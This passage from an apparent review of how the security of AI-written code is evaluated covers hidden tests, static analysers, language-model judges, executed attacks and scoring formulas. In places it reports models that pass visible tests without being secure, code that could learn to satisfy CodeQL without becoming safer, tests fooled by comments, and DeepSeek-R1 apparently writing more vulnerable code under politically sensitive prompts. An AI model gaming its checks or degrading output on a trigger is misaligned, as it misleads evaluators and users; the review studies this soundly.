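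The tests are only partly at fault, because the specifications did not state a minimum password length. A customer with an existing five-character password could reasonably object to the stricter program, as could an organisation that wanted the longer minimum to the test. Neither could cite the specification in support.

Farinha examined the same problem in DualGauge. Of the 23 tasks that newly passed all their security tests, 17 failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributes seven of these failures to a security requirement that the test did not allow for. In one of the seven, involving encrypted connections, a published source supports the stricter code. In the other six, the code follows practices that are defensible but not required by any cited standard.

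Of the remaining ten failures, four occurred because the tests expected some other detail missing from the task description, four because the programs did not run as the test intended, and two because the model made mistakes. GPT-4o had read the code and marked every security test as passed for two of the four programs that did not run as intended, so those two apparent security gains are not real.

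To see how much the test values mattered, Farinha replaced BaxBench's short passwords, short secrets and invalid card numbers with values that follow published standards, then retested the programs from the two agent comparisons. With the new values, the requirements led to 20 working and secure programs against 17 for the neutral prompt in one comparison, and 19 each in the other. Farinha designed this check after seeing the original results, and the differences are too small to be conclusive. The results suggest that unsuitable test values hid some successes, but not a large overall advantage for the requirements.

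Farinha proposes giving models the security requirements and scoring how many of the applicable ones the code meets. An evaluator could then tell whether code fails a requirement because the model can't satisfy it, the manual lacks it, or a test contradicts it. Someone would first have to establish which requirements apply to each task, and Farinha did not check whether the study's selection was correct or complete. Such a benchmark would also no longer measure what happens when a user doesn't mention security, which CWEval and LSCBench were designed to measure.

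### Security tests as part of the specification

A written requirement can leave details open, whereas a test contains actual inputs and expected results. Liang and colleagues studied the effect of showing models some of the security tests before they write code. They took 31 Python tasks from CWEval and two similar collections, and split each task's functional and security tests into a visible and a hidden group. The hidden security tests check the same property as the visible ones, but with different kinds of attack. For instance, if a visible test disguises a web address in one way, a hidden test may disguise it in another. A model that merely memorised the visible inputs would fail the hidden security tests.

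The experiment covered nine combinations of model and task collection, with five attempts per task. Some prompts contained only the written requirement, while others also included all the visible tests. On average, including the tests raised the share of programs that passed all the hidden tests by 19.3 percentage points. Qwen3-32B improved most, from 22.2% to 73.3% on the CWEval tasks. Functional tests alone also helped the three models tried on CWEval, but less than the full set did. This is what one would expect if models lack information about both the attacks the code must resist and the ordinary values it must accept.

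The tests improved results in seven of the nine combinations and worsened them in two. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one collection, the share of programs that both worked and were secure fell from 89.1% to 81.8%. With the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on another, more programs worked but fewer were secure. Liang and colleagues suggest that tests can distract a model from the written requirement or make it focus on particular values.

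Passing the visible tests was also an unreliable sign of security. When models had seen these tests in advance, 389 programs passed them all, but 73 of those (18.8%) failed a hidden test. When models had seen only the written requirement, 213 programs passed the visible tests, and 12 of those (5.6%) failed a hidden one. Showing models the tests produced more programs that passed everything (316 compared with 201), but it made passing the visible tests less informative, probably because some programs handled the attacks in those tests without solving the general problem. For example, one program for checking web addresses passed every visible test but accepted addresses that hid their true destination in ways those tests didn't cover.

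Models can also receive test results after writing their code. Liang and colleagues ran the visible tests on the 465 programs that models had written from the requirement alone, gave the models a summary of any failures, and let them revise up to twice. The models revised 252 programs, and 80 that had failed the hidden tests then passed them all. No program that had passed all the hidden tests before revision failed any afterwards. Each revised program can be compared with its original, so these results give stronger evidence that tests can help a model repair its code than the comparison between prompts does.

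The study's most important limitation is its small number of tasks. It includes 2,705 runs but only 31 tasks, and none of the differences between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models were mostly modest open ones with their extended reasoning switched off. More rounds of revision also would not fix programs that pass every visible test but fail hidden ones. In one condition, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed every visible test in all 55 attempts, so it received no failures to correct, although ten of those programs failed a hidden functional or security test.

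## Judging security by reading the code

Liang and colleagues could count the programs that failed hidden tests because every task came with attacks to run. Many evaluations have no such attacks and instead have a static analysis tool, a language model or a person read the code and decide whether it contains the weakness. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) surveyed nine papers on the subject from leading software engineering venues in 2025 and found that eight evaluated the code with static analysis tools.

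### How a static analysis tool reaches a verdict

The simplest rules look for dangerous patterns. One rule might report every call to Python's `eval()`, and another every database command that a program builds by joining pieces of text. Such rules are fast, but they also report harmless uses, such as `eval()` on text that the programmer wrote.

Other rules trace data from where untrusted input enters the program, such as a field in a web request, through assignments and function calls. The tool reports a weakness if the value reaches a sensitive operation without first passing a safeguard that the rule recognises. In a website that uses the short version of `read_file`, the tool would follow the file name from the visitor's request, through `os.path.join`, to `open`. If the tool has only the function, the code contains no request, and the trace may have nowhere to start.

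A trace can also break partway. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a login function that takes a token from a request's headers, decodes it and unpacks it unsafely with Python's pickle. CodeQL reported nothing, while Bandit and the language model GPT-4o both flagged the code. Tessa and colleagues think CodeQL lost track of the token inside a `try` block, Python's construct for handling errors. But the function receives the headers as an ordinary argument, so CodeQL may not have recognized them as untrusted input.

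### One rule and five programs

Peng and colleagues show how a rule can both miss insecure code and flag secure code. Their example is CodeQL's rule for incomplete URL checks, which SecurityEval uses for a web-redirect task. The rule looks for operations that programmers often misuse when checking an address, including Python's `in`, `startswith` and `endswith`. Of five solutions to the task, four were insecure. CodeQL caught two of these and missed the other two, which differed only slightly from the first pair. It also flagged the fifth solution, which was secure.

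The rule describes how programmers usually write a bad check, but the danger depends on which addresses the program accepts. A programmer can make the same faulty comparison with an operation that the rule doesn't list. And `endswith` can be correct if the program has already isolated the host and compares it with `.example.com`, including the first dot.

Firouzi and Ghafari found a similar case in code by GPT-4o. The program used a text pattern to restrict redirects to `example.com`, and neither CodeQL nor Semgrep reported a problem. But the program never checked the host directly, so an address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` might still get through. A browser treats `example.com` in that address as a user name and goes to `evil.com`.

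### How often the verdicts are wrong

A tool's *recall* is the share of insecure programs that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of flagged programs that are insecure.

In 2022, Siddiq and Santos gave GitHub Copilot the 130 SecurityEval prompts and checked each answer for the weakness that its prompt targeted. CodeQL found the weakness in 24 answers (18.46%) and Bandit in 14 (10.77%), but the researchers found it in 96 (73.84%) by reading the code. Even if all of CodeQL's warnings were right, it caught only 25% of the answers that the researchers flagged. The manual count is also uncertain, because the researchers did not confirm it by attacking the code and some of the prompts are vague about what the code should do.

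A year later, Bhatt and colleagues reported much better figures for the detector in CyberSecEval. They labelled 50 model answers by hand in each of eight programming languages, and the detector had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. This test probably favoured the detector, because the team had built the prompts from code that the same detector had flagged, so the answers were likely to contain the kinds of mistake its rules covered. The detector also flags risky coding practices in general, which is easier than establishing that a specific vulnerability exists.

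Bhatt and colleagues designed the detector to handle incomplete code, but when Peng and colleagues ran it on the benchmark's original insecure samples, it flagged only 29% of them. The two results concern different code, so both can be correct. They show that a detector's recall on one set of programs may not hold for another, even within a single benchmark.

Firouzi and Ghafari made the most careful recent comparison with human judgement. They used 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks, with a prompt that made it criticise and improve its own code. One reviewer checked every program for the weakness that its task targeted, and a second independently checked one program per task. The two agreed almost perfectly. By their labels, 39% of the programs were vulnerable.

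| Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both tools agree | 30% | 76% |

Semgrep rated 60% of the programs secure and the reviewers rated 61% secure, but these totals are close only because Semgrep's two kinds of error cancelled out. It missed nearly half of the vulnerable programs, and nearly half of its warnings were wrong. The study covers one model and one language, and other tools or newer rules might do better.

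Human reviewers can make mistakes too, so Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, used executable security tests as the standard. They collected 63,684 programs written by 12 models for 899 tasks and examined those that worked. Static analysis tools reported the relevant weakness in 15% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones, so a relevant warning was very weak evidence that a program would fail its security test.

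They explain that the typical flaw is something missing, such as an input check or a salt in a password hash. A rule can match a dangerous call, but a missing check often leaves no pattern to match.

If these errors affected all models equally, a comparison between models could still be right. Siddiq and Santos suggest using automatic tools to compare models quickly. In their study, CodeQL, Bandit and the manual review each found vulnerabilities in more programs from Copilot than from the open model InCoder, but only a few more.

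Assuming equal errors is risky when the tool used to test a model also helped train it. Tessa and colleagues give the example of HexaCoder, a training method that uses CodeQL to produce examples of secure code. A model trained this way could learn to avoid what CodeQL detects without becoming safer in other respects, and a test with CodeQL would not reveal this.

Broken code distorts comparisons as well. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), by the same group, found that CodeQL rated 98.5% of the code from the PromSec method secure, but only 15.5% both worked and satisfied all the analysers. Much of this gap comes from code that didn't work, so it doesn't measure CodeQL's errors alone. But the paper also found that the tools were especially likely to rate non-working code as secure.

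### What static analysis is good for

Static analysis remains popular because a rule, once written, applies to any number of programs, whereas an expert has to write a new attack for each task. Sajadi and colleagues could hardly have written attacks for the 21,294 issues in their study of patches. A static analysis tool also gives the same result every time it applies the same rules to the same code, which a person or a language model may not.

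*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) defends CodeQL on these grounds. The researchers applied the same 41 rules to every method they compared, including 12 rules that earlier researchers had written for specific test scenarios. They don't treat a clean result as proof of security. They also inspected 40 programs by hand, half of them flagged, and repeated the comparison on a benchmark that adds a second tool. This is a reasonable use of static analysis, although 40 programs are too few for a precise error rate.

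Reading is also the only option for code that cannot run, such as a fragment of a program whose other parts are unavailable. Some flaws, such as a password written into the source code, are easier to see in the text than to demonstrate.

Static analysis can also serve as a first filter. In RealSec-bench, Wang and colleagues pass the tool's warnings about the generated code to a panel of language models, which classify each warning as real or false. A final model then reviews their answers alongside the surrounding code and the path the data takes, and can overrule them. The panel can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover a weakness the tool never reported. Similarly, requiring two tools to agree raised precision to 76% in Firouzi and Ghafari's comparison but left 70% of the vulnerable programs undetected.

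### Why a language model needs a rubric

A language model can also judge the code without a list of fixed patterns. It can take into account what a program is for and detect a missing check. But "Is this code secure?" is a vague question, and two judges may answer it differently because they look for different weaknesses.

A dispute about the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 shows how hard it is to judge security by reading code. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reported that the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases under an ordinary prompt and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. A language model scored every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this judge, a CrowdStrike analyst scored 85 random answers with the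 same framework, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

That is good agreement, but the judge's 9% error rate is about as large as the reported effect. If errors were equally common under both prompts, they would mostly hide a real difference rather than create a false one. But the company tested 121 combinations of prompt wording, and 85 answers are too few to show whether the judge was equally accurate for all of them.

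In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, forum user gersonkroiz tried to repeat the result with 20 tasks, two of the sensitive phrases and a control. A judge using the same five-point scale found no noticeable difference. It rated 85% of the answers vulnerable even when the prompt had no sensitive phrase. A commenter suspected that the tasks were too hard or that the judge was flagging safe code, and gersonkroiz, who has no security background, couldn't rule out either.

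The commenter then read the task list and recommended a separate *rubric*, a written standard for the verdict, for each task. One task asks for a function that finds a user in a database by name. The judge should pass the code if it uses a parameterized query and fail it if it pastes the name into the command. Another task asks for a web page that displays the visitor's search term. That code is secure if it encodes the term so that the browser shows any commands in it as text instead of running them. A judge with a general scale has to work out these standards again for every answer and decide how much to deduct for lesser faults.

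gersonkroiz replied that a second experiment had already done something like this. Its judge answered a yes-or-no question specific to each task, such as whether the code was vulnerable to SQL injection, and again found no noticeable difference. Nor did a third experiment, which used static analysis on 282 tasks from a later version of CyberSecEval. After reading DeepSeek's answers, the commenter accepted that the model really was writing insecure code about 85% of the time on these tasks.

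The rubric therefore didn't change the outcome of this replication, but it lets readers check the verdict. With the five-point scale alone, nobody could tell at first whether the 85% figure reflected bad code, unsuitable tasks or a bad judge. That figure doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's 19%, because the tasks were different.

Naming a weakness may help a model find it. GPT-4o had repeatedly presented the redirect code with the `@` problem as secure, but it found and fixed the remaining flaws when Firouzi and Ghafari mentioned open redirects or encoding tricks in the prompt.

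But a rubric that lists acceptable defences, like a CodeQL rule, can fail to cover secure code that uses a different approach. Suppose a program loads all the users and compares their names in Python. SQL injection is impossible, but the database rubric doesn't cover the program because it neither uses a parameterized query nor inserts the name into an SQL command. DualGauge's tests avoid this problem by accepting any defence that stops the attack.

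### How accurate the judges are

DualGauge runs the program on the attack input, then gives a language model the code, the output, a record of which lines ran and the required result. Patir and colleagues use a model because the output alone can be ambiguous. In their example, two programs return the same empty result when given a malicious path. The record shows that one rejected the path at once, while the other tried to open the file and failed.

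Patir and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-5 nano, against human labels for 307 test results, about half of them from security tests. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.895. Two larger models scored 0.906 and 0.891, so a more capable judge made little difference. They think this is because the judge only has to decide whether one attack succeeded.

The judge's accuracy was about 0.92 for input validation but only 0.67 to 0.75 for SQL and code injection, which had just five or six cases each. When Patir and colleagues simulated how the judge's errors would affect their ranking of models, the same model came first in at least 98.7% of the simulations. The judge seems adequate for ranking models, but any single verdict could well be wrong.

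Farinha found some of these wrong verdicts when using DualGauge with GPT-4o as the judge. For example, the two programs mentioned earlier never ran under the tests but still passed, because attacks that never reached a running program counted as failed attacks.

The judge made other errors. One task is to write a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers, and a security test calls it for position 10<sup>15</sup> to check whether the function limits its work. The judge passed a program that ran until the software stopped it after 60 seconds. On 12 tests for another task, the program correctly rejected the SQL injection, but the judge gave no verdict, which DualGauge counts as a failure. In two of 371 verdicts, the judge justified a pass by citing a security requirement that the code mentioned only in a comment.

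A comment can claim a defence that the code doesn't contain. Rahman and colleagues therefore delete all comments before a model reads the code. Their method, SPLASH, doesn't ask for a verdict at all. A model receives the finished program twice, once with instructions to review its security and once to review its style, and each time the method measures how probable the model finds each piece of the existing code. For a piece of code *t*, the score is

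*d(t)* = log *p*(*t* | style review) − log *p*(*t* | security review)

A high score means that the model is likely to leave the code unchanged in a style review but likely to change it in a security review. If a check is missing, the score tends to rise on the line where the check should have been.

When the candidate programs for a task included both secure and insecure ones, SPLASH picked a secure one 74% of the time, compared with 54% for a random choice. On a sample that a leading language model also judged, SPLASH succeeded in 77% of cases and the language model in 68%. The language model was better at finding the faulty line, which it ranked first in 70% of cases, compared with 54% for SPLASH.

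SPLASH compares only programs written for the same task, because scores from different tasks are not comparable. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the task explained 57% of the variation in whether working code was insecure, while the model explained only 6%. All the methods that judged code by reading it, including asking a plain yes-or-no question, did poorly on tasks whose security tests enforced a rule missing from the prompt.

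Some reported accuracies are much higher. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that a small model trained as a judge reached 95.5% accuracy on a dataset of secure and insecure code, compared with 50.2% for CodeQL and 60.9% for CyberSecEval's detector. These figures come from a single dataset, and the judge may have learned features of it that have little to do with security. Caution is warranted because Risse and colleagues' classifier did well using word counts alone.

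### How much of the score comes from the checker

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), who also developed DualGauge, review the field in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). They argue more broadly that much of the security researchers report is "a property of the checker rather than of the code". A static tool can miss a route that an attacker could use, or fail to recognise an unusual but effective defence. In both cases, the score depends on what the tool's rules cover.

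The review's main evidence is a survey of benchmarks. The first ones matched code against known patterns or relied on warnings from static tools. Later ones added scoring by language models, and the newest test code by attacking it while it runs. According to the review, most benchmarks still use static checks on single functions. Many methods that add security advice to the prompt have also been tested only with static tools, so their reported gains may partly reflect the tool rather than more secure code.

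The review also describes programs whose security a reader could misjudge. Some appeared to follow the relevant security principle but were still open to attack, while others blocked the attack with a defence that wasn't on the researchers' list. Checking code for familiar defences therefore doesn't reliably show whether a program resists an attack.

Patir and colleagues don't measure how much of the reported security is due to the checker. Their experiments use benchmarks that run attacks, so they don't compare static verdicts with the results of attacks on the same programs. Rahman and colleagues' figures of 15% and 12% come closer to such a comparison. The clearest evidence that reported security depends on the checker is Dai and colleagues' BigCodeBench result, in which three tools gave very different security scores to the same code.

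## Judging security by attacking the running code

Instead of reading code, an evaluator can run it on a hostile input and observe what happens, as in the `secret.txt` test of `read_file`. An input or short program that triggers a weakness this way is a *proof-of-concept attack*. The evaluator judges the code by whether the attack succeeds, regardless of which safeguard the code uses.

Yu and colleagues attacked each of 28,984 working programs from their CASE-Bench experiments and also checked it with two static analysis tools, CodeQL and Joern, using rules for the weakness in question. The two methods gave different results for 36.8% of the programs. Static analysis missed 40% of the programs that the attack broke, including some whose bounds check was off by one. It also flagged 27% of the programs that withstood the attack, though some of these may have a flaw that the attack didn't trigger.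 The tools made mistakes even on code whose status was known, missing 17% of the original vulnerable versions and flagging 13% of the fixed ones.

### What a test can observe

CWEval's security tests all run the generated code, but they check different things depending on the weakness. Often they need to check only the returned value. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* describes a CWEval path traversal test for JavaScript that creates real files, runs the program and checks the content it returns.

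Some weaknesses don't affect the value a function returns. A search function might return the right result for a hostile pattern, but take hours and block every other user. To catch such weaknesses, the test measures running time and fails any program that exceeds a limit.

Memory errors in C and C++ are harder to detect, because a program that reads past the end of a block of memory often keeps running and returns a plausible result. Evaluators therefore build the program with a *sanitizer*, a tool that adds checks to memory accesses and reports illegal ones as they happen.

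An attack can also do damage while the program returns a normal response. For example, an injected database command might delete records while the page shows its usual message. A test for this has to check the stored data after the attack.

If the reply contains the text of a secret file, there is little doubt that the attack worked. Exceeding a time limit is weaker evidence, because the evaluator chose the limit and a slightly slower program may be no easier to attack.

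For CASE-Bench, Yu and colleagues decided in advance which effect would count as a successful attack on each task, such as a sanitizer report or an action the user had no right to perform. A program counts as secure only if it passes the functional tests and the attack then runs to the end without causing that effect. If the test environment fails, they repeat the run. Without these rules, a program that never started could pass, as Farinha found in DualGauge.

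### Attacks on a live web service

BaxBench, by Vero and colleagues, applies the same idea to complete web backends. It pairs each of 28 scenarios with each of 14 frameworks, giving 392 tasks in six languages. Each scenario defines the requests the program must answer, their contents and the expected responses.

The evaluator starts the generated program in an isolated container and sends it requests over the network, as a website would. It begins with ordinary requests. In the calculator scenario, it sends a short sum and checks that the result is right. It then sends two attacks the same way, both of which a secure program rejects. One contains program code in place of a sum, and the other contains an expression whose result is so large that computing it could exhaust the server.

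The tests use only the defined requests, so one set works for all 14 frameworks. A static analysis tool would need separate rules for each language and often for each framework.

The server's replies don't always show whether an attack succeeded, so BaxBench can also inspect files in the container, read the application's database and monitor the program's memory use. In the scenario that converts zip archives to text, the tests check whether the program reveals a secret and whether the attack has overwritten or deleted any files. Another test reads the database to check whether the program stores passwords in readable form. No visitor could read the database this way, but the test shows what a thief with a copy of it would get.

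In the version that Vero and colleagues published in 2025, the attacks succeeded on average against about half of each model's working programs. The models were worse at writing both working programs and secure ones in less popular frameworks.

### Letting a model write the attacks

Security experts wrote BaxBench's tests and attacks by hand, which takes about three hours per scenario. To reduce this work, *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to produce the scenarios, functional tests and attacks. GPT-5 directs the process, and four models, including GPT-5, write sample solutions.

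The main difficulty is that neither the programs nor the tests are known to be correct, so when a program fails a test, the fault could lie in either. The pipeline handles this in two phases. In the first, GPT-5 repairs the failing programs using their execution logs. It doesn't see the test code, so it can't simply fit the programs to a faulty test. In the second, it judges every combination of program and test, merges these judgements into one verdict and decides whether to change the test or the programs. If no program passes all the tests at the end, the pipeline discards the scenario.

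For each attack, the pipeline builds a reference pair of one secure and one insecure solution. It runs the attack on a sample solution, and GPT-5 decides from the code and the logs whether the result is right. GPT-5 then writes a counterpart by removing the weakness from an insecure solution or adding it to a secure one. GPT-5 works from a description of the weakness and doesn't see the attack. The pipeline accepts the attack only if it succeeds on the insecure version and fails on the secure one, and if the changed version still passes the functional tests. After five unsuccessful rounds, the pipeline drops the attack.

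The pipeline also gives GPT-5 tools that make false alarms less likely. A path traversal test, for example, can plant a random string in a file on the server. The attack succeeds only if the program returns that string, which it is very unlikely to do by accident.

Making a new scenario takes about two hours of computing and costs less than $4, and a person needs about 15 more minutes to check it. Von Arx and colleagues made 40 new scenarios this way.

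### How well the generated tests hold up

A reference pair is weaker evidence here than in CWEval, because the model that wrote the attack also wrote one half of the pair and judged the result. Von Arx and colleagues therefore had the pipeline write new tests for BaxBench's 28 scenarios, then ran the new tests and BaxBench's expert-written ones on the same generated programs. GPT-5 had no web access, and its training data predated BaxBench, so it could not have copied the experts' tests.

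The two sets of functional tests agreed on 80.9% of the programs. Most of the strong disagreements came from four scenarios, and in all four the researchers found a fault in BaxBench:

- In a scenario for unsubscribing from a newsletter, the test emails began with blank lines, contrary to the standard for email. Programs that followed the standard rejected them.
- In a scenario that turns images into an animation, the test read a duration in milliseconds as if it were in seconds. It failed all but a few programs, and those few had set the duration wrongly.
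- One specification didn't make clear whether a profile page should arrive as text or as a file.
- The login specification ended with a line that, read strictly, required users to be logged in before they could register. The generated test followed that line and was wrong about what anyone would want.

These faults had survived in a benchmark that experts wrote by hand. They concern functionality, but they also affect the joint pass rate.

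The two sets of attacks differed much more. The generated attacks marked more than twice as many programs insecure as the experts' attacks did. They still missed 164 insecure programs that the experts' attacks caught, out of 2,227 that passed both sets of functional tests. The largest group of misses involved passwords stored in readable form, because GPT-5 never proposed looking in the database. In 74% of the missed cases, the pipeline had discarded an attack because it did not reliably separate secure from insecure versions.

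The higher count of insecure programs could mean better attacks or more false alarms. One of the researchers read all 71 generated security tests and found only one unsound. In 11 scenarios, the generated tests covered the same weakness more thoroughly than the tests by BaxBench's experts. For example, the experts had tried one kind of malicious file against an image-sharing service, and the pipeline tried three. In six scenarios, the pipeline also tested for other weaknesses. The experts had attacked a file search service only through the file path, while the generated tests also checked whether the search text could reach the operating system as a command.

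Three of the researchers and a colleague then rated the tests for 12 scenarios, half from BaxBench and half new. They judged the attack sound in about 97% of their ratings. In only 71% did they expect it to catch most insecure programs, and they rarely agreed on this question. None of the raters was fully independent, and several members of the team had built BaxBench.

Attacks that try to exhaust a server's resources were the clear exception. BaxBench's experts usually looked for a small request that consumed a lot of memory. The pipeline often sent many requests at once instead, and it is normal for a server to use more memory when it handles more requests. The defence against such attacks often belongs in the web server's configuration, which the model doesn't write. At least one rater rejected each attack of this type. The researchers also found some of BaxBench's own resource tests unreliable,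 and left the whole category out of their main results. Their claim elsewhere in the paper that attacks produce no false positives holds only when the observed effect clearly harms someone.

The attacks also depend on which programs the pipeline derives them from, normally solutions in one Python framework. When von Arx and colleagues used solutions in a JavaScript framework instead and ran the resulting tests on the same set of programs, they found command injection in 5% of working programs and code injection in 4%. The Python-based tests had found neither. The ranking of models barely changed, so the choice of framework matters less for comparing models than for estimating how much of their code is insecure.

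### When no test gives a clear answer

Some weaknesses are hard to demonstrate by attack, so *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks where possible and language models to judge the rest. Its benchmark has 98 tasks in five programming languages, all derived from vulnerabilities in the internal code of the Chinese company Alibaba. The model being tested writes or repairs one function in a complete project. If its code fails the functional tests, it gets the error messages and up to three chances to fix the code. Only working code goes on to the security tests.

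For SQL injection, command injection and memory errors, those tests are proof-of-concept attacks. For weak cryptography, passwords in the source code and information leaks, an odd number of language models review the code, and the majority vote determines the result. For instance, logging in works the same whether passwords are hashed with an outdated function or a strong one, so a test of the login page would not reveal the difference.

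BaxBench checks the database for readable passwords, and LSCBench runs the program and checks whether it leaks protected data. Such tests are possible once the evaluator knows where the data will be and what must not appear there.

Security experts wrote SecCodeBench-V2's tests, and others reviewed them twice and filled gaps that pilot runs had revealed. This is sensible, but BaxBench's experts were careful too, and some faults in their tests were found only when someone ran a second set of tests on the same programs. Voting by the panel of judges evens out random mistakes but can't correct a misconception that most of the judges share.

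### Executed tests that check the wrong thing

A test can run the program without checking whether the attack did any harm. The LSCBench team read selected tests from seven other benchmarks and found one such case in SALLM, a set of 100 Python tasks. The task involves deleting files, and the security test should establish that an attacker can't delete a protected one. It checks that the program returns the expected error message, but not that the file still exists. A program could therefore pass after deleting the file, or fail because it refused the request in different words.

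In another example, a SusVibes test for the web framework Django checks whether the code calls a particular protective function, so a program that achieved the same protection in another way would fail. Zhao and colleagues had reviewed and revised their tests to make them less dependent on the original fix, but this one evidently still depends on it. These are individual tests chosen by a team with a competing benchmark, and *Last Secure Code Benchmark* states that they don't support a ranking of benchmark quality.

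The team found a more widespread problem in the security tests it had planned to use from CVE-Factory, the source of most of its scenarios. CVE-Factory is a collection of public vulnerabilities, each with a runnable project, a fix and tests. Many of the security tests searched the source code for a keyword or the wording of an error message. Others checked whether a package name appeared in a list, and some never loaded the project. In one case, adding a one-line comment to the vulnerable code made it pass.

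The five experts on the team, helped by a coding agent, rewrote the tests for all 226 selected vulnerabilities. The new attacks had to enter the program from outside, as a real attacker would, and to observe what the program did. Three rules dealt with ways to pass without being secure:

- The security tests may not judge the program by its source text.
- The functional tests must use the same entrance as the attack, so a program that closes the entrance fails them.
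- A test that can't run counts as failed, not skipped.

### Programs with a known verdict

Reading a test doesn't always reveal such faults, so evaluators also run it on *control programs*, for which they know the right verdict in advance. LSCBench and CASE-Bench used six kinds of control between them. A dash means the control doesn't depend on that verdict.

| Control program | Functional tests | Security tests | Used in |
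|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable original | Pass | Fail | Both |
| Fixed version | Pass | Pass | Both |
| Independently written secure version | Pass | Pass | CASE-Bench |
| Program that refuses every request | Fail | – | CASE-Bench |
| Empty solution | Fail | Fail | LSCBench |
| Vulnerable original with the fix in comments | – | Fail | LSCBench |

Running the tests on the original, vulnerable program shows whether the attack works. If the program passes the security tests, those tests can't detect even the flaw they were written for. If it fails the functional tests, passing them may already require the security fix.

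Running the tests on the fixed version exposes security tests that reject safe code. It also reveals functional tests that depend on the vulnerable behaviour, and projects that no longer build or start properly. For LSCBench, a script ran the new tests on both the vulnerable and fixed versions in a fresh environment, and the tests gave the right verdicts for 215 of the 226 vulnerabilities.

These two controls can't show whether a test accepts any fix other than the developers' own. The SALLM test would probably pass both, since the original code would delete the file without printing the expected message and a fixed version would print it.

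Running the tests on **an independently written secure version** of the code reveals tests that only one particular fix can pass. In CASE-Bench, this version passed the tests in 143 of the 145 tasks. The other two tasks stayed in the benchmark because the developers' code passed their tests.

This control also checks whether the tasks are fair to the model. In 51 tasks, the developers' fix changed several files, but the model may replace only one piece of code, and the other files remain vulnerable. An attack could then succeed through a file the model was not allowed to change. The reviewer who wrote the secure version worked under the same restriction, so if that version passes, the task can be solved.

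A program that refuses every request stops all attackers, but it also stops all legitimate users, and only functional tests can detect the second problem. If such a program passes those tests, they are not thorough enough. Yu and colleagues had to strengthen the functional tests for six tasks. Their tests include harmless inputs that take the same path through the program as the attack.

Running an empty solution can reveal security tests that pass only because the program doesn't work. A program that refuses requests still runs and replies, but an empty one may prevent the whole service from starting. When the LSCBench team ran empty solutions on 762 candidate tasks, eight did not give the required result. In most of these, the service could not start without the missing code, so the attack had no effect and the security tests passed. The team removed all seven scenarios that contained these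 tasks.

**The vulnerable original with the fix in comments** exposes tests that search the source text. The team inserts every line from the developers' fix into the vulnerable code as a comment, so the text contains the entire fix but the program behaves exactly as before. If a security test accepts this version, its result can't be based on the program's behaviour. The CVE-Factory test that accepted one added comment would fail this check, as would any test that looks for a protective function's name without checking that the program calls it.

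Neither benchmark used all six controls. LSCBench has no independently written secure versions, so its controls give less assurance that an unconventional defence would pass. CASE-Bench didn't try the version with comments, but its verdicts depend on observed effects, so they should be less prone to that error.

Control programs are also simpler than the varied code that models write, so Yu and colleagues had people check the verdicts by attacking generated programs manually. The manual results matched the verdicts in 95.7% of cases, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.90 out of 1. After the team made the start-up scripts for three tasks more stable, repeated runs gave the same verdicts for all 145 tasks.

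### What a failed attack leaves open

Even a test that passes every control covers only the attacks its designers thought of. Yu and colleagues examined how much this matters by writing three variants of the attack for each of 40 tasks, for example by encoding the hostile input differently. The variants broke 7.3% of the programs that had withstood the original attack. The true share of these programs that are vulnerable could be higher, because each task had only three variants, all targeting the same weakness.

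The choice of attacks can matter far more, as the doubled count of insecure programs in the BaxBench comparison suggests.

A successful attack with a clearly harmful effect proves that a program is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is secure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in SecCodeBench-V2, since a program that passes may still be vulnerable to an input they didn't try. For this reason, von Arx and colleagues treat the share of programs that pass as an upper limit on the share that are secure. As long as the attacks are sound, adding more of them can lower that figure but not raise it.

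## How results are scored, and what the scores show

An evaluation with many tasks and several attempts at each produces thousands of verdicts, which evaluators have to reduce to a few numbers. Depending on which numbers they choose, the same verdicts can make a model look fairly safe or very unsafe.

### The formulas, with an example

Suppose a model writes *n* programs for one task and *c* of them pass. The team behind HumanEval proposed a formula for the chance that at least one of *k* programs, picked at random from the *n*, passes:

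1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of selections of *k* programs in which every program fails. For *k* = 1, the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, the ordinary pass rate.

Peng and colleagues use this formula twice in CWEval, each time averaging the results over all tasks. The average is *func@k* when *c* counts the programs that pass the functional tests, and *func-sec@k* when *c* counts the programs that pass both the functional and the security tests. With one attempt, func-sec@1 is the joint pass rate.

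The same program has to pass both the functional and the security tests. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) also explicitly requires this for its scores. Without this condition, five attempts would count as a success if one program worked but was insecure and another was secure but broken, although nobody could safely use either.

Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues added two measures in *Smarter, but Not Safer* (2026). The *functionality-security gap* is func@k minus func-sec@k. The *conditional vulnerability rate* is the share of working programs that are insecure. If *p* programs work and *b* of those are secure, the rate is (*p* − *b*)/*p*.

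Suppose two hypothetical tasks have 100 programs each, and 80 of the programs for each task work. In task A, 50 of the working programs are also secure, while in task B none are.

| | Task A | Task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| func@1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| func-sec@1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Gap at *k* = 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| func@10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
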